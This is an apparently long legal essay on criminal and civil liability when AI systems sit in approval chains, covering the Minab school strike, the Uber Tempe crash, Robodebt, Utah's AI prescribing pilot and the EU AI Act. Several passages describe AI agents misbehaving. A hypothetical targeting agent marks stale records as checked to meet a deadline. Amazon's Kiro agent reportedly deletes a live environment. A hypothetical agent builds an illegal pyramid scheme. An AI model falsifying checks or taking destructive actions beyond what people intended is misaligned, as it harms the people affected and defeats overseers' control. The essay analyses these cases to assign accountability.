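The analyst did roughly what the data officer in the test chain failed to do. If the rules required only an entry in the tool, the analyst did the job properly, and whoever left the tool unconnected to the target database is at fault. That may be a management failure by many officials over many years, and such a failure is very hard to turn into a criminal charge against any one of them.

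The people who later reviewed the building are in a weaker position. If one of them had the 2019 note and a duty to correct the entry, a prosecutor could charge that person with dereliction. But if the note was in a system the reviewers couldn't open, they may have been careful and still missed it.

The case against the commanders depends on how specific the warnings were. A banner notice that some intelligence on Iran was old would be weak evidence, because every large target database contains old entries. An alert on the school's record that nobody had checked the building for years would be much stronger. Even that alert wouldn't make it virtually certain that the building was civilian, so a commander who ignored it would not meet the ICC's usual standard of intent. A court that accepted recklessness as sufficient would ask whether the commander had a good reason to take the risk.

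Speed would be a poor reason for not checking the old entries, since the commanders set the pace. They could have left the flagged buildings out of the first wave and attacked them later, even if checking every old entry beforehand would have delayed the war and lost them the element of surprise.

It is also possible that one officer decided to ignore the alerts and another approved the list without knowing this. The first might then be reckless and the second merely mistaken. If the first officer's decision led directly to the strike, a prosecutor could argue that he helped to direct the attack, even though someone else approved the target.

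The missile crew probably knew only a set of coordinates. Their legal position could change if there was time to react between missiles. Airwars records at least two hits, and Orenstein counts three. A surviving teacher said the second came less than a minute after the first, too soon for anyone to assess the damage. Other accounts say that after the first hit the principal moved children to a prayer room and telephoned parents, which suggests a longer interval. If someone watching saw children and had the means to divert the next missile, failing to do so might be a separate and more serious crime.

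Rona thinks the people who made the policies behind the strike could be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out. He points to Hegseth's attacks on "stupid rules of engagement" and his preference for "maximum lethality". These remarks could help show Hegseth's attitude, but a prosecutor would need to connect them to a change in procedure that led to the strike on the school. A defence secretary is a civilian, but he is in the military chain of command, and a court might find that he effectively acts as a military commander. He would then be subject to the "should have known" standard. A prosecutor would still have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. The case against Hegseth as a superior therefore probably depends on first showing that this person was reckless, in a court that treats recklessness as enough for the crime.

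### Which courts could try them

The ICC lacks jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it, as Rona notes. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction through a special declaration, even for past events, but prosecutors could then also investigate Iranian officials. The same UN report that condemned the Minab strike accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so the government has good reason to hesitate. The UN Security Council could also refer the case to the court, but the United States could veto the referral.

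A court-martial is the most practical option. But American military law has no separate list of war crimes, and prosecutors usually charge ordinary offences such as murder, manslaughter or dereliction. Kumar quotes Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, who says that charging a targeting decision as murder or manslaughter is like forcing "a square peg through a round hole". Dereliction fits better, though it would mean treating the deaths of more than 100 children as a failure to do a job. Military prosecutors generally have five years to bring a dereliction charge.

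American federal courts can try soldiers and civilians under the War Crimes Act. Rona argues that the Act already punishes failures to take precautions, because it incorporates Article 27 of the regulations attached to a 1907 Hague treaty. Article 27 requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. It doesn't mention schools, but Rona thinks a school in an Islamic republic could qualify.

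Rona's reading would solve the problem of intent, but it is far from certain that a judge would accept it. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, and a primary school may not count as a building dedicated to science or religion. Rona sees no prospect of a prosecution under the present administration. He argues that a later administration could still bring charges, because the statute allows the death penalty when victims die and offences punishable by death have no time limit. A presidential pardon would prevent those charges.

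Foreign courts could act if a suspect travelled to a country whose law covers war crimes committed abroad by foreigners. Some of those countries may set a lower mental standard for guilt than the ICC does, but their prosecutors would still need evidence from a military that has not shown its report to Congress. A German case suggests how prosecutors might treat an honest mistake. In 2009, Colonel Georg Klein called in an air strike on two fuel tankers near the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case the following year because they concluded that he had believed only insurgents were there.

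Iranian courts could claim jurisdiction because the deaths occurred in Iran, but the suspects are unlikely to appear before them. In December, Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) reported a lawsuit over the strike. A civil judgment might bring compensation or force the release of evidence, but it wouldn't convict anyone of a crime.

### Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021

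Two earlier American strikes suggest what the military is likely to do on its own. On 3 October 2015, a gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building that the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without it. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that did have the list, but nobody there realized that the target was on it.

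The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged none of them with a crime. The investigation found that some personnel had broken the law of war, but Kumar quotes the military's explanation that the term "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The drone's operators had followed an aid worker's car for hours, believing he was preparing a bombing like the one that had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport three days earlier. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

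| | Kunduz | Kabul | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Fighting in the city | Fear of an imminent bombing | Deadline for the attackers' own opening strikes |
| Missed information | No-strike list | Signs that the man was an aid worker | 2019 note, recent images and reported alerts |
| Known outcome | Discipline for 16 people, no criminal charges | No punishment | Inquiry unpublished in July |

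The reported facts at Minab are worse for the approvers than in either earlier case. The building was a fixed target in a campaign that the United States had planned, and the software had reportedly alerted people that their information was old. If the military follows its past practice, the most likely result is still a few reprimands.

The ICC had more power over the Afghan strikes, because Afghanistan was a member. In 2020, its appeals judges authorised an investigation that could include American forces. In 2021, the prosecutor announced that he would focus on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State instead. The court may therefore not pursue a strike even when it has jurisdiction, and prosecutors would still have to meet its demanding standard of intent.

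### If an AI agent had launched the missiles

Suppose CENTCOM had given an AI agent the target database and authority to launch missiles without a human confirming each strike, and the agent had read the school's old entry, scheduled an attack and launched. The agent would have been an autonomous weapon, but the original mistake would have been the same.

Removing the missile crew would matter little, because they were probably innocent anyway. The commander who started the agent would become the clearest candidate for having launched the attack, but his state of mind could be harder to prove. He might have approved a region and a type of target without ever seeing the school's entry. A prosecutor would then have to rely on what the commander knew about the whole database to show that he recognised a danger to this particular building.

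Criminal responsibility would depend largely on who bypassed the warnings. If the commander changed a setting so that the agent would strike buildings with out-of-date records, that decision would be excellent evidence of recklessness, perhaps better than a hurried approval of a long list. He would have accepted the same risk for every such building, and the log might record when he made the change.

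The case would be weaker if the agent bypassed the warnings itself. Suppose the commander told it to strike 1,000 targets by midnight and to respect all alerts, and it marked old entries as checked because it could not meet the deadline otherwise. A commander who knew from tests that it did this could be reckless. One who had no reason to expect it would probably be innocent of the attack. The court would then consider the people who had tested and certified the agent, who would be guilty only if they had the required mental element themselves.

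Even the charge of dereliction might fail. If the army gave the agent the job of reading the dates on targets' records, and no regulation made a human responsible for checking its work, a prosecutor might be unable to identify a duty that anyone neglected.

An agent could also have prevented the deaths. With access to the 2019 note, recent satellite images and the school's website, it might have noticed the contradiction in seconds and refused to launch. A commander who then ordered it to proceed would know far more than the Minab commanders reportedly did. If the agent had warned him that the building was almost certainly a school in session, he could be guilty even under the ICC's standard of intent.

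## A civilian test: AI agents in companies and public services

A civilian AI system can kill many people without anyone committing an international crime. A war crime requires a link to an armed conflict. A crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, which under the Rome Statute must further the policy of a state or an organisation. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. If the outdated dose table in the hospital test chain killed 1,000 patients in 200 hospitals, the deaths would be widespread, but they would not amount to a crime against humanity because nobody was attacking the patients.

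The Statute's definition of extermination includes depriving people of food and medicine in order to destroy part of a population. Even in peacetime, a government could commit this crime by telling a benefits agent to cut off a minority's rations for that purpose, and a vendor who knowingly kept the agent running could be an accessory. Civilian harm that does not amount to an international crime falls under national law, where the international doctrines serve only as models.

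### Which doctrines carry over

The idea of acting through an innocent agent carries over most easily to civilian cases, because national courts developed it long before the ICC existed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies it to AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms. An AI agent planning an attack could split it into errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a match, and give each to a different person. Because each errand is lawful and the people hired don't know the plan, they are innocent, and the user who ordered the attack is guilty.

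National law also punishes aiding a crime and conspiring to commit one. These rules have the same limits as their international versions. Aiding requires a crime to assist, and conspiracy requires an agreement to commit one, whereas the hospital's approvers agreed only to treat patients.

Superior responsibility mostly does not apply in companies and public services. The ICC can convict civilian superiors over their subordinates' international crimes, but a hospital manager isn't normally guilty of a nurse's crime merely for failing to prevent it. The nurse can't use the limited defence of superior orders in Article 33 either, because it applies only to crimes before the ICC.

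The largest difference is in the mental element. The ICC usually requires intent or near certainty, while many countries punish a person who causes a death through carelessness. How careless the person must have been varies a lot. German law punishes ordinary negligent killing with up to five years in prison, but English law requires gross negligence, which is much harder to prove.

### Gross negligence manslaughter

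The leading English case, *Adomako*, concerned an anaesthetist who didn't notice that his patient's oxygen tube had come loose during an eye operation. An expert said a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds. Adomako took several minutes, and the patient died. The House of Lords upheld his conviction in 1994. A prosecutor has to prove that the accused owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the death and was bad enough to be criminal.

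The doctor in the hospital chain owed her patient a duty of care and approved a fatal dose without looking up the maximum, but *Rose*, a 2017 decision about an optometrist, weakens the case against her. Honey Rose failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly, and he died five months later of a condition that a proper examination would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. It held that the risk of death must have been serious and obvious from what she knew when she breached her duty, and that what she would have learned from a proper examination did not count.

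Under *Rose*, a prosecutor can't treat the doctor as if she knew what she would have found by looking up the drug. She saw a dose with a green mark beside it. Unless the dose itself would have alarmed a competent doctor, she would probably be acquitted. The administrator who never read the table's date has a similar defence. The vendor's release manager might too, even though comparing the table with the regulator's notices was the manager's job. The possibility that an unchecked table contains a fatal error doesn't make the danger obvious. The release manager's defence would be much weaker if they had opened the regulator's notice about the heart drug.

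Causation is also hard to prove. In 2020 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Ceon Broughton, who had failed to get help for his girlfriend after she took a drug at a festival. An expert put her chance of survival with treatment at 90%, and the judges held that this left a reasonable doubt about whether treatment would have saved her. The hospital approvers could make the same argument if the patient was already gravely ill, but not if the correct limit would certainly have saved her.

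Working in a bad system doesn't necessarily protect a person from conviction. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in Leicester, was covering for absent colleagues on a day when a computer failure delayed test results. A six-year-old boy died, and in 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter.

An American case is closer to the hospital chain. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, couldn't find a sedative in an automated medicine cabinet, so she overrode the cabinet's restrictions and took out a paralysing drug by mistake. The drug killed her patient. A jury convicted her in 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. Vaught's mistake was easier to condemn than the test doctor's because her vial carried a paralysis warning, while the information on the doctor's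 screen was reassuring.

So the civilian chain may have the same gap as the military one, at least in England. A German prosecutor would have an easier case, although the doctor could invoke the principle of trust and say that she had no reason to doubt the table.

### Executives with the power to prevent a violation

American food and drug law can hold much more senior people criminally responsible. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. Park consulted the company's lawyer, who told him that the divisional vice-president was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned a few months later, conditions had improved, but they still found signs of rodents near the food.

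Park said he had done all he usefully could by relying on dependable subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. Under the rule it applied, now called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive is guilty if his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct a violation and he failed to do so. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove he intended the violation or knew of it. The executive can defend himself by showing he was powerless to prevent it. Park's defense was harder to make because inspectors had earlier found similar conditions in another Acme warehouse, so he had reason to know that his system of delegation wasn't working.

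The doctrine resembles superior responsibility but avoids its greatest weakness in AI cases, because nobody in the warehouse needed a guilty mind. Holding food in unsanitary conditions was an offence regardless of intent, so the crime on which the executive's guilt depends would still exist if a machine performed the last step.

Park was fined $250, but courts can also send people to prison under the rule. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose products had caused a salmonella outbreak, though neither had admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

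The same statute covers medical devices, including some medical software. If the hospital's agent counts as a device, and the old dose limit made its labelling false or dangerous, a prosecutor could charge the vendor's chief executive without proving that he had heard of the table. The charge would be for selling an unlawful device, not for killing the patient. Outside fields such as food, medicine and the environment, American law rarely makes executives guilty on this basis.

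### Convicting the organisation

A company acts through people, so courts have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Krook explains that English law traditionally looked to a few senior people who represented the company's "controlling mind and will". This test favours large organisations, where those people seldom see the details. In 2023, Parliament began extending it to a wider range of senior managers.

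Some American courts have gone much further. In the early 1980s a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The law required the bank to report withdrawals above that amount, but the bank filed no reports. It argued that no single employee had known both the facts and the rule. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knows one part of the reporting requirement, another knows a second part and another a third, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1987.

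Suppose a hospital pharmacist knows that the regulator has halved the heart drug's maximum dose, and the administrator knows that the agent's table is two years old, but neither has told the other. A court that pooled what they know could help convict the hospital of an offence that requires knowledge. Other courts are wary of pooling. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a contractor's knowledge in a civil fraud case by combining what innocent employees each knew. Pooling fails in the original hospital chain anyway, because no approver knew anything worth adding.

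British law has an offence better suited to an organisation in which everyone is a little careless. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any individual manager is guilty. The penalty is mainly a fine, which a public hospital pays from money meant for patients.

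| Rule | Who can be guilty | Likely result in the original hospital chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence manslaughter (England) | An individual | Probable acquittals, unless someone had a clear warning |
| Responsible corporate officer (US) | An executive | Possible for the vendor's chief executive, if the agent is an unlawful medical device |
| Pooled knowledge (some US courts) | The organisation | Fails, because nobody knew a relevant fact |
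| Corporate manslaughter (UK) | The organisation | Possible for the hospital or the vendor, depending on senior managers' decisions |

The hospital's managers gave doctors three minutes for 60 orders and made nobody responsible for keeping the dose table current. That is close to what the 2007 Act describes, but prosecutions of hospitals have had little success. The first NHS trust to stand trial for corporate manslaughter was acquitted in 2016, when the judge stopped the case for lack of evidence. In 2025 a jury acquitted a London trust of corporate manslaughter over a patient's suicide but convicted it of a health and safety offence, which is easier to prove.

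### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and was checking work messages.

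The investigators also traced a series of decisions at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The investigators blamed the crash on Vasquez's inattention. They listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing causes.

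In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because she had one task and a camera inside the car recorded her not doing it. The decision to remove the second crew member probably seemed defensible to the people who made it, and there is no similar recording of what they foresaw. In Britain, prosecutors could at least have considered a charge of corporate manslaughter based on how Uber organised its testing.

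### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no machine learning, but it passed through more officials than either test chain. From 2015 to 2019 the government used automated income averaging to claim that it had overpaid people's benefits. The system spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had truthfully reported earning nothing while unemployed, the system treated the difference as evidence of an overpayment and left them to disprove it. The averaging was unlawful. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people.

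A royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023, but the anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that hundreds of people complained, and that an inspector found the decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An investigation began in April 2025.

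Its results came in March 2026. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two officials who engaged in serious corrupt conduct and clears the other four. Mark Withnell, a manager in the department that ran the scheme, intentionally misled social services officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. He knew about advice the social services department had given in 2014, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the social services department, intentionally misled the ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017.

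Neither official faces prosecution as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt, and didn't refer them to prosecutors. The investigators had examined all six people and heard from more than 40 witnesses, but the key admissions they obtained can't be used in a criminal trial. An inquiry that can compel officials to answer questions may therefore learn who knew what in an approval chain but be unable to give prosecutors evidence they can use at trial.

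Both findings of corruption concern what an official told somebody else in the chain. Withnell's conduct resembles that of the data officer who falsifies the depot's record, since he misled people whose work the next approval depended on. But the data officer uses the others to kill, which is plainly a crime, whereas collecting an unlawful debt isn't necessarily one. The officials who only passed the scheme along were even harder to hold responsible. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, was among the four cleared. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission found he failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments.

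### Approved permissions at Amazon

In December 2025 Amazon engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the agent decided to delete the system's environment and rebuild it. A service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in part of China.

Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro normally asks before it acts. But this doesn't fully account for the agent's part, because the agent chose the deletion that the engineer had made possible. Whoever granted the permissions approved a range of actions and probably never pictured this one.

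Nobody committed an obvious crime. Laws against computer misuse generally require unauthorised access or intentional damage, and here the access had been granted. The hospital's administrator, who allowed the agent to read records and control pumps, is in a similar position. If the agent deleted the pumps' settings overnight and a patient died, a prosecutor would need to show that the administrator had recognised, or should have recognised, that those permissions put lives at risk. The best evidence would be a previous incident report about the same agent. Having clicked to approve a permission request would be weak evidence, because Anthropic's testers rarely refused even dangerous commands.

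Krook takes the problem further by imagining a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend a crime and the developer didn't foresee this one, so perhaps nobody is guilty. Across five such scenarios, Krook finds only one clearly guilty party among 20. This count somewhat overstates the gap in responsibility, because five of the 20 are the AI agent itself, which no court would convict. Many of the other results depend on what the person knew. But Krook is right that crimes requiring intent, such as most frauds, are more likely to leave a gap than crimes of negligence.

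### Utah's prescribing pilot

Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne creams to adults in Utah under an agreement with the state. It may choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and must refuse or refer severe cases and pregnant patients. A death is very unlikely, but the pilot is interesting because its designers planned from the start for the approver to withdraw.

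Published accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then prescribes on its own to 500 patients while a physician reviews its decisions daily, after the fact. In the last stage, a physician reviews a sample every week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter start, with two independent physicians approving every prescription. Weekly retrospective reviews follow, then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. To leave the first stage, a system must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of the conditions that should make it stop.

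In the first stage, a physician who approves a harmful prescription is in much the same position as the doctor in the hospital chain. Once physicians review prescriptions only after they are issued, they can't prevent the first injury but might prevent the next. By the last stage, no human may ever see a particular patient's prescription. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a month and makes a certain mistake in one of every 100. A random audit of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including that mistake.

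Every prescription still goes out under a licensed physician's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls this person the prescriber of record and says the arrangement keeps responsibility with the correct party. That may work for a malpractice claim or a licensing complaint, but in a manslaughter trial, a name on a prescription the physician never saw would prove very little. The prosecutor would have to look for the physician's own failure, such as approving an unsafe protocol or ignoring a pattern in the audits.

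Automation bias could also make the 95% threshold easier to reach if physicians see the system's choice before making their own, and the higher agreement would strengthen the case for reducing their role. A better test would have them choose a treatment first. The pilot has a useful safeguard, though, because any severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns every prescription to human review.

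An approval chain can also leave out the people best placed to object. Utah had earlier allowed another company, Doctronic, to automate prescription renewals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of that agreement only after the system went live and urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board now has a working group that reviews new proposals.

Utah hasn't granted anyone immunity from prosecution. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. A state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so,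 whether it needed federal permission before the pilot began. If a company sells a device without the required permission, its executives could be prosecuted under the rule used to convict Park.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the human approver directly. Article 14 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires an organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

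These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring and decisions on public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A future Robodebt that used AI to reclaim benefits would fall under the earlier date. The Act might not cover the original Robodebt at all, because it isn't meant to apply to software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's division by 26.

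Breaking the oversight duties will lead to administrative fines, not criminal convictions, but the duties could still serve as evidence in a manslaughter trial of what a careful organisation does. A hospital that allowed its doctors three seconds per order would struggle to argue that it had given them the support the Act demands, and the same evidence could help the doctor's defence.

### Paying compensation and being guilty

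A court can order someone to pay for a harm without deciding that they committed a crime. The claimant usually has to show only that their case is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An employer normally pays for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. An insurer may cover that compensation, though nobody can insure against a prison sentence.

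California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil claims and doesn't make anyone guilty of manslaughter. If someone sues a person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system, the defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, including that the defendant didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. In the hospital chain, if the patient's family sued the vendor, it couldn't use the defence that the agent had acted by itself, but it could argue that the hospital should have checked the table.

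The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further because it requires no fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay if a defect causes death, injury or certain other losses. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm, a judge can presume either, provided the claimant shows it is likely.

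The directive fits the hospital death well. A manufacturer is liable if its product becomes unsafe because it lacked an update that was within the manufacturer's control, and the vendor could have updated the dose table. The vendor might reply that the table is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. That argument seems weak when the software automatically turns the information into a dose. The family wouldn't have to prove that any employee overlooked the regulator's notice, let alone which one.

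In the Uber and Robodebt cases, victims received money from organisations that no criminal court convicted. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. The Australian government refunded the unlawful debts, paid compensation in a class action, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

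## Naming the responsible person in advance, and liability without fault

After the Uber crash and Robodebt, it took years to establish who had known what. An organisation could avoid some of that work by deciding who will answer for an AI system before switching it on, and by keeping a proper record of each approval. Governments could also make someone liable without requiring proof of fault.

### The Senior Managers Regime

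Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to name responsible people, and it now covers most financial firms. Parliament created it in response to a parliamentary commission, which complained after the 2008 financial crisis that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. People in a long chain of approvals can escape blame in the same ways.

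A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must write a statement of responsibilities setting out what that person is in charge of. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but only if it proves that the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The original plan required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government abandoned this requirement before regulators used it.

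Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB when the bank moved about five million customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform failed, and normal service didn't return until December. A company in the same group ran the platform and had told TSB in writing that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised this supplier properly.

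The commander in the military chain relied on certificates in much the same way. Under a similar rule, a tribunal could ask whether he had done enough to test them, without asking whether he meant to attack a civilian. But Abarca's penalty was a regulator's fine, and breaking a management duty wouldn't make the commander guilty of killing anyone. The main benefit would probably come before a system goes live, because someone who expects to have to explain it has a good reason to ask awkward questions.

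### Authority, evidence and time

Naming the commander would achieve little unless he could stop the agent. He can already refuse to sign a target list, but he would also need the power to withdraw the agent from service even when his superiors want the strikes to continue.

American policy on suppliers is moving the other way. In June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), it calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A supplier's executive could then be the person named as responsible for a targeting system, learn that the army is using it on occupied homes, and have no right to switch it off without that approval.

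The named person also needs access to the evidence. The date on the depot's record may be in another agency's database, so he must be able to open other approvers' files and order checks on them. A summary of their work isn't enough.

The responsible person also needs time. If a proper check of one record takes five minutes, even a spot check of 60 records takes five hours. An army that gives him only 20 minutes makes it impossible for him to take reasonable steps.

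It may also be unclear what the named person is answering for. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the component that identifies a target, the one that validates it and the one that attacks may change with the circumstances. An army using such a network would have to name someone for each operation, because a person responsible for only one drone or database would see too little of the operation.

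### The moral crumple zone

Organisations may be tempted to name whoever is nearest the machine. The danger is that this person becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a description that partly fitted the Uber driver. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but Elish argued in a 2019 article that the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

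One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A presidential commission called the operators' actions the main factor that turned the fault into a serious accident, though it also criticised their training, their written procedures and the design of the control room. The green mark on the doctor's screen has a similar flaw to the control panel light.

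A senior person can also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. A company could appoint a well-paid head of AI accountability with no power over the engineers, then dismiss that person after a disaster. The Senior Managers Regime offers some protection because an outside regulator approves the appointment and must judge the manager by what someone in that position could have done. An army that chooses its own accountable officer has no outside regulator to do this.

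The person named should therefore be someone who controls the staffing, the pace and the decision to keep using the system. At Uber, that would have been whoever cut the test crew from two people to one. In the hospital, it would be the manager who gave doctors three minutes for 60 orders.

### Recording what each approver saw, asked and changed

A named person who wants to show that he took reasonable steps will need records, and so will a prosecutor who thinks he didn't. A useful log would need at least these fields:

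| Field | What it could help prove |
|---|---|
| The screen as the approver saw it, with any warnings and the age of the data | What information was available at that moment |
| How long it was open, and which details the approver opened | Whether the approver had a real chance to read it |
| Questions the approver asked, and the answers | Suspicion, or a good reason for trusting a colleague |
| What the approver changed, refused or overrode | Whether the approver noticed a danger, and the response to it |
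| The versions of the software, database and settings, and who last changed them | Whether someone earlier in the chain hid or removed a warning |
| The number of approvals waiting and the time allowed | Whether the approver or a manager chose the pace |

In the military chain, this log would show that the depot's date was in a folder the commander never opened. That would help clear him of recklessness but suggest that he was careless. If he had opened the folder and then asked an engineer to hide the dates, prosecutors could use the same log to convict him.

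A log of what an approver saw and clicked can't show what he understood. A warning that stayed on his screen for ten seconds is evidence that he knew of the danger, but someone who dismisses 50 warnings a day may not have read that one. Approvers who know about the log may also learn to click on every detail to look careful.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified each match. Organisations using high-risk systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which is a short time for a manslaughter investigation. The Act doesn't apply to systems that armies use exclusively for military purposes.

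Secrecy is the greatest weakness of approval logs. An army will normally hold the log itself and classify it, and a vendor may claim that parts of it are trade secrets. Lubanga's trial at the ICC nearly collapsed in 2008 over a similar problem. Prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents, mostly from the UN, by promising confidentiality. Some of these might have helped the defence, but the prosecutors couldn't hand them over. The judges halted the case, and the trial began only in January 2009, after the providers relaxed their conditions.

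Secrecy can hurt defendants as much as prosecutors. The ICTY sentenced Tihomir Blaškić to 45 years in prison in 2000, when Croatia was still withholding many of its wartime records. A new government opened the archives, and in 2004, with much more evidence available, the appeals judges overturned most of his convictions and cut the sentence to nine years. The proof that an approver objected to a strike could likewise be in a classified log. Armies could reduce the problem by depositing a sealed copy of the log with a military court or an inspector outside the chain of command, so that the officers under investigation couldn't alter it and a judge could decide who may read it.

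### Strict criminal liability

Many countries impose strict criminal liability for offences such as selling unsafe food, which means prosecutors don't have to prove even carelessness. The rule under which the supermarket president John Park was convicted came close to strict liability. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake tried to reach a similar result for AI weapons through joint criminal enterprise.

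A legislature could do this more directly by making it an offence to deploy an autonomous weapon that strikes a civilian building. In the military chain, the prosecutor would then have to prove only that the commander deployed the agent and that it struck the caretaker's home, so the commander's trust in the data officer would be irrelevant.

But he would be just as guilty in law if he had checked everything and the caretaker had moved in that morning. He would not then be a criminal in any moral sense, and calling him one would weaken the word for commanders who deserve it. Imprisoning him would be worse. In 1985 Canada's Supreme Court held that a law violates the Charter of Rights if it allows imprisonment for an offence to which even a careful person has no defence.

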